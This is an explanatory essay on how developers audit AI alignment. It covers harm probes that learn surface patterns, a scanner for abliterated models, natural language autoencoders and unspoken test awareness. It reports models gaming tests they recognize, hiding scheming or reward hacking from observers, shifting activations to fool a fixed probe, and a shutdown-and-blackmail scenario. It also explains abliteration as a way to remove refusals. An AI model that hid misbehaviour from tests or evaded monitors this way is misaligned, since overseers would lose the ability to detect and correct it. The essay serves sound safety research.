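OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) divides the company's methods into three groups and discusses what each can reveal and its limits. The first is fixed tests for known risks. The second is monitoring behavior as it occurs, in training and in actual use, along with simulating deployment. The third is adversarial auditing, in which people or AI systems search for situations where the model misbehaves.

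The groups have different limitations. Fixed tests can only cover risks that somebody has already thought of, and OpenAI discusses evaluation awareness in connection with these tests. Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios and can catch unexpected behavior, but only after the model has misbehaved. An adversarial audit can find a failure nobody predicted, but if it finds nothing, the search may not have been good enough.

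OpenAI ran into the first of these limits in 2026 with a model trained to work for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited use inside the company, the model showed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. Those tests will help with the next model, but they cover only failures that have already happened.

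Outsiders find the published scores hard to interpret because, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the alignment tests. In November 2026, the research organization Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

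More testing reduces some of this uncertainty. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test cases, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 percent of cases from the same source. With 10,000 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.03 percent. But neither limit applies to situations that the source never produces.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* therefore distinguishes behaving well where people can check from behaving well for reasons that will still hold where they can't. Behavioral tests can rule out a candidate reason if it predicts different behavior in a situation an auditor can construct. The keyword rule is easy to rule out once someone thinks of a harmful request without a keyword. Apollo Research raises the hardest case when it says that its own training may have removed scheming or taught the model to hide it better.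 A model that hides its scheming whenever it might be observed would pass every test that a model that doesn't scheme would pass.

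## Probes and other internal tools for auditing safety training

Auditors can also use a probe to test whether a safety-trained model has a concept of harm, and an ablation to test whether its refusals depend on that concept. But the auditor of the refusal model needs to know whether the concept will still control refusals when a request is unlike anything in training, and neither test shows this.

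### Probes that learn a narrow rule

A probe for harmful requests takes little extra compute, because it reads activations the model computes anyway. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes for seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one public dataset of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. On new examples from the same two datasets, the probes were more than 98 percent accurate.

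Wang and colleagues then applied the probes to three other collections, one harmless (Dolly) and two harmful (HarmBench and AdvBench). Here are the results for two of the models, restated as the share of requests that the probe flagged as harmful:

| Model and harmful training collection | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly, flagged | HarmBench, flagged | AdvBench, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTails | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
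| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BeaverTails | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

A perfect probe would have flagged nothing in Dolly and everything in the other two. Wang and colleagues report accuracy losses of 15 to 99 points, but their detailed results show losses of 56 to 99 points on the harmful collections and 4 to 21 on the harmless one. A badly placed threshold could explain some of this, since a probe can score harmful requests above harmless ones and still misclassify many of them. But in the last row, the probe flagged harmless questions more than ten times as often as harmful ones, so the threshold can't explain all of the loss.

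Several controls show that the failure came from reliance on surface patterns. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100 percent accurate on familiar data, so the probes could have scored well from wording alone. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 percent of them as harmless. The probes also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40 to 80 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process.

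A detector can overfit, as the model can. The harmful and harmless training examples came from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the label, just as location predicted the label in the task with stars and moons. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has hardly processed the text, were 94 to 98 percent accurate on familiar data.

The probe's score is also weak evidence about the model's safety training. Probes on base models, which had no such training, did about as well on familiar data and failed about as badly on other data. When Wang and colleagues asked three safety-trained models directly, the models identified 96.5 to 99.8 percent of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmful, so they could evidently recognize harm that the probes missed.

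The same problem had appeared in probes for truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found such probes failed on simple negations, and it therefore prioritizes how well its own probes transfer to new data.

Better training data helps. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained probes on a mixture of seven safety benchmarks and tested them on nine models. Their best probe had an AUC of 0.955 on new prompts from the mixture and 0.883 on the three benchmarks they had marked in advance as hard. When they left out one benchmark at a time, comparing a prompt's activation with the average for each class held up better on the hard benchmarks than using a boundary optimized to separate the training examples. The optimized boundary separated the classes better on the training mixture, but it probably fitted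 more of that mixture's peculiarities.

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two data leaks in their first experiments. Item numbers in some prompts correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both training and test data. After they fixed both leaks, probes for harmful requests had an AUC of 0.873 to 0.886 on requests from an outside source, compared with 0.607 for a classifier using word frequencies. A probe can therefore learn more than vocabulary, but an auditor has to check whether a particular probe has done so.

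### From recognizing harm to refusing it

Even a reliable probe for harmful requests doesn't predict what the model will do with them. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. The probe for harmful requests correctly gave this a score of 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe responses gave it only 0.069. The model refused, as the second probe predicted.

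The response probe is closer to what an auditor wants. It reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. On requests Li and colleagues kept out of training, it predicted unsafe responses with an AUC of 0.983 for Llama and 0.889 to 0.938 for three other models. Among harmful requests alone, the AUC for Llama was still 0.973, so the probe did more than recognize harmful requests. But other AI models judged which responses were unsafe. The held-out requests were also of the same general kind as the training ones, so the result doesn't show that the probe would predict unsafe responses to a new kind of request.

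Testing whether refusals depend on a particular direction is difficult. Li and colleagues compared three standard methods of measuring such effects, and on all four models the methods gave different results for which effects were large. An auditor's conclusion could therefore depend on the method chosen.

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal can depend on a single direction in a model's activations. People now use a technique called abliteration, which removes that direction from the weights, to make models that comply with almost any request. This shows that the direction controls refusals, but not what activates it, which could be the harmfulness of a request or a list of keywords.

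### Scanning for altered safety training

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner meant to detect when somebody has removed a model's safety training. It runs 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The scanner averages the activations for each side, draws a line through the two averages and measures how far apart the groups lie along it:

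$$\text{separation}=\frac{\mu^+-\mu^-}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average positions of the two groups, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a group. If the harmful prompts average 10, the harmless ones average 2 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. A model passes if its lowest separation across the three concepts is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and fails below 2.

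Messenger tested 14 models, half of them ordinary chat models and the rest base models or models altered to comply. Messenger checked the thresholds by leaving out one model at a time and calibrating on the others. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71 percent, but with so few models the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 42 to 92 percent. The separations were also imprecise, since their confidence intervals had a median width of 3.4, nearly as large as the passing score.

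Models with higher separation for harmful content tended to comply less often with 20 harmful requests (correlation −0.55). The rank correlation was weaker (−0.42) and not statistically significant. The scanner flagged one ordinary chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, which had a separation of only 1.39 and complied 95 percent of the time.

Messenger sorts the altered models by what happened to their activations:

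| Kind of model | Example | Separation | Direction compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or removed | Base models, Dolphin | 0.5–1.4 | – |
| Abliterated, weaker separation | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | Similarity 0.30 |
| Abliterated, separation intact | Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | Similarity 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned to comply | DarkIdol 1.2 | 5.45 | Preserved |

DarkIdol would pass the scan, even though it complied 97 percent of the time. Like the coding models in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, it still separated harmful from harmless requests and mostly answered both. Messenger thinks this kind of measurement can't detect such changes.

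For the abliterated Gemma model, Messenger relies on a second check, which requires a trusted copy of the original model for comparison. Gemma's direction had a similarity of 0.84 to the original's, above the required 0.8, so comparing directions alone would not have caught the change. The check would have to rely on a change in separation or use a stricter cutoff.

The scanner checks for missing safety training, but it can't show whether the training generalized. A model that uses the keyword rule could separate "explosive device" from "birdhouse" just as well as a model that recognizes harm.

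### Turning activations into text

Probes and scanners detect only what researchers build them to detect. An auditor who hasn't thought of the keyword rule won't build a probe for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more open-ended tool, which Anthropic used in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

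A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close to the original as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

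$\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The description is the only link between the two models, so it has to contain information about the activation. The formula doesn't require the description to be readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary text summaries, and they penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The final models recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

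The tool can also lead researchers to an explanation they had not considered. In the audit, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

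The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of a passage on Korean history named a source that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text but had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking, so they treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means.

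Another experiment tested one such hypothesis. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt stating that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common, so the model's choice did depend on the information about the reward that the descriptions had captured.

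Anthropic also tried the tool on a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system and hide that it did so. AI agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause without the training data, but they did not find significantly more of the individual bad behaviors. An autoencoder trained on a later layer did not reveal the root cause.

### Unspoken recognition of a test

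The audit's most important finding for safety training was about evaluation awareness. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured this systematically. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the response and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. Of 50 transcripts of real coding work, 2 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested in anything it wrote.

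Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognizes a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the activations toward a direction representing being tested and fell when they pushed them the opposite way. It also fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they rewrote to be more realistic, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

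The percentages are still useful only for comparisons, because a transcript counts as aware if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the rate depends on how many descriptions are checked. If each description had a 1 percent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 39 percent of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate on real coding work suggests that such mistakes are much rarer than that. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model stated openly, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

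Unspoken awareness of being tested matters because a model that learned the narrow rule "behave well when this looks like a test" would score perfectly on every test it recognized. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. Anthropic's researchers responded by steering the model's activations away from evaluation awareness as part of the audit.

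If a model misbehaves more when researchers suppress its recognition of a test, either its good score depended partly on that recognition or the steering disrupted something else. Steering in a random direction as a control can help distinguish the two. If the model still behaves well, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because some recognition may remain. Researchers can use the autoencoder to check whether the suppression worked, but this alone does not show that Opus 4.6 would have behaved worse if it had not recognized the tests.

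### Misbehavior without an internal conflict

Much of the hope for internal auditing depends on a misbehaving model internally representing that it is doing something wrong. The detector for sleeper agents relied on this assumption when it used yes-or-no questions about danger. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that this approach works only for models that conceal what they know, because a model that treats its harmful behavior as right has no internal conflict for a probe to detect.

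The objection also applies to models that have no harmful goal. In their study of reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training can leave a model well behaved in chat but misaligned when it uses tools. They warned, as quoted by Haralambiev, that such models "may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment". A model may have learned to act one way in chat and another with tools, without any mechanism that compares the two. Searching its chat activations for signs of deception would then find nothing, because the model isn't deceiving anyone.

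When the keyword rule misses a harmful request, the refusal model has no conflict either, because it has classified the request as harmless.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can detect a trigger for misbehavior if the trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. Ordinary training may never produce such triggers, so the proof shows that this limit is possible, not that it is likely. A more practical concern, which doesn't depend on the proof, is that a clean result from a lie detector is evidence only against lying, and a model can fail outside its training without lying.

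### Training against the detector

If a probe can detect harmfulness, developers might train the model to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that mostly complied with harmful requests, one because somebody had abliterated it and the other because it had no refusal training. A similar experiment used a probe for dishonesty on a third model. If $z(h)$ is a linear probe's score for activation $h$, with positive values meaning harmful, each token adds

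$$\max(0,\;1+z(h))$$

to the training loss. The penalty disappears once the score is −1 or lower. A second term in the loss limits changes on ordinary requests.

With a fixed probe, the models soon learned to move their activations to the safe side of the boundary while still giving harmful answers. A probe measures activations along one direction, and a model can shift them along that direction without changing the computation that produces the answer.

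Continually updating the probe on the model's current activations during training gave much better results. The model gave far fewer harmful answers, was more honest under pressure, and kept nearly the same general abilities. A new probe trained afterward could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as a probe on the original model, so the training had not hidden these concepts from future probes.

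However, the models seldom learned to refuse. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that "bomb" can mean a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This answer is harmless, but the model may have learned to avoid harm in general, or it may have learned to look for a harmless meaning of the words. The second strategy could fail when a request has no harmless meaning. The models also gave fewer harmful answers under two kinds of attack that the training did not include, which favors the first explanation.

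After training of this kind, an audit needs a marker that the developers did not train against.

### How much a marker changes the odds

Suppose somebody did develop a marker that could tell narrow fits from general ones. Here is an invented example of what it could do. Of 100 safety-trained models that all pass the same tests, 20 have learned a narrow rule. The marker is right about 80 percent of the models in each group:

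| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned a narrow rule | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Learned a general rule | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Half of the 32 flagged models are false alarms, even though the marker is right 80 percent of the time. Of the 68 cleared models, 4 have a narrow rule, so clearance reduces the risk from 20 percent to about 6 percent, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

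The probability that a flag is correct depends on how common narrow rules are among the models tested. If only 5 of the 100 models had a narrow rule, the same marker would flag 23 models, 4 of them correctly. If 50 did, it would flag 50 models, 40 of them correctly, but 10 of the 50 models it cleared would also have a narrow rule. Nobody knows the true proportion for safety-trained models, so an auditor would have to guess it to estimate the probability that a flag is correct.

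A second marker with the same accuracy could help. If its errors were independent of the first marker's, running it on the 32 flagged models would leave about 16 flagged by both, of which about 13 would have a narrow rule. But two markers that use activations on the same familiar requests would probably share some errors.

Repeated checks make a false pass more likely. Suppose a developer keeps retraining a model and checks the marker on five versions, all of which still follow the narrow rule. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 67 percent.

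The assumed 80 percent is also optimistic. Messenger's scanner reached 71 percent on a probably easier problem, detecting whether safety training was missing or altered rather than whether it had failed to generalize. Nobody has measured how accurately any marker separates narrow from general safety training in large language models.

For now, a low separation score gives an auditor reason to suspect that a model's safety training is missing, but a high score isn't enough to clear the model. An intervention can show that a behavior depends on some internal feature in the situations the auditor tried. Natural language descriptions can suggest which tests a model recognized and which odd rules it might be following, and the auditor can then write new tests to check these suggestions. None of these results is enough to certify that safety training will hold in untested situations.

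In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team lists generalization as a subject of basic research and wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The team also wants better ways to monitor activations directly, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
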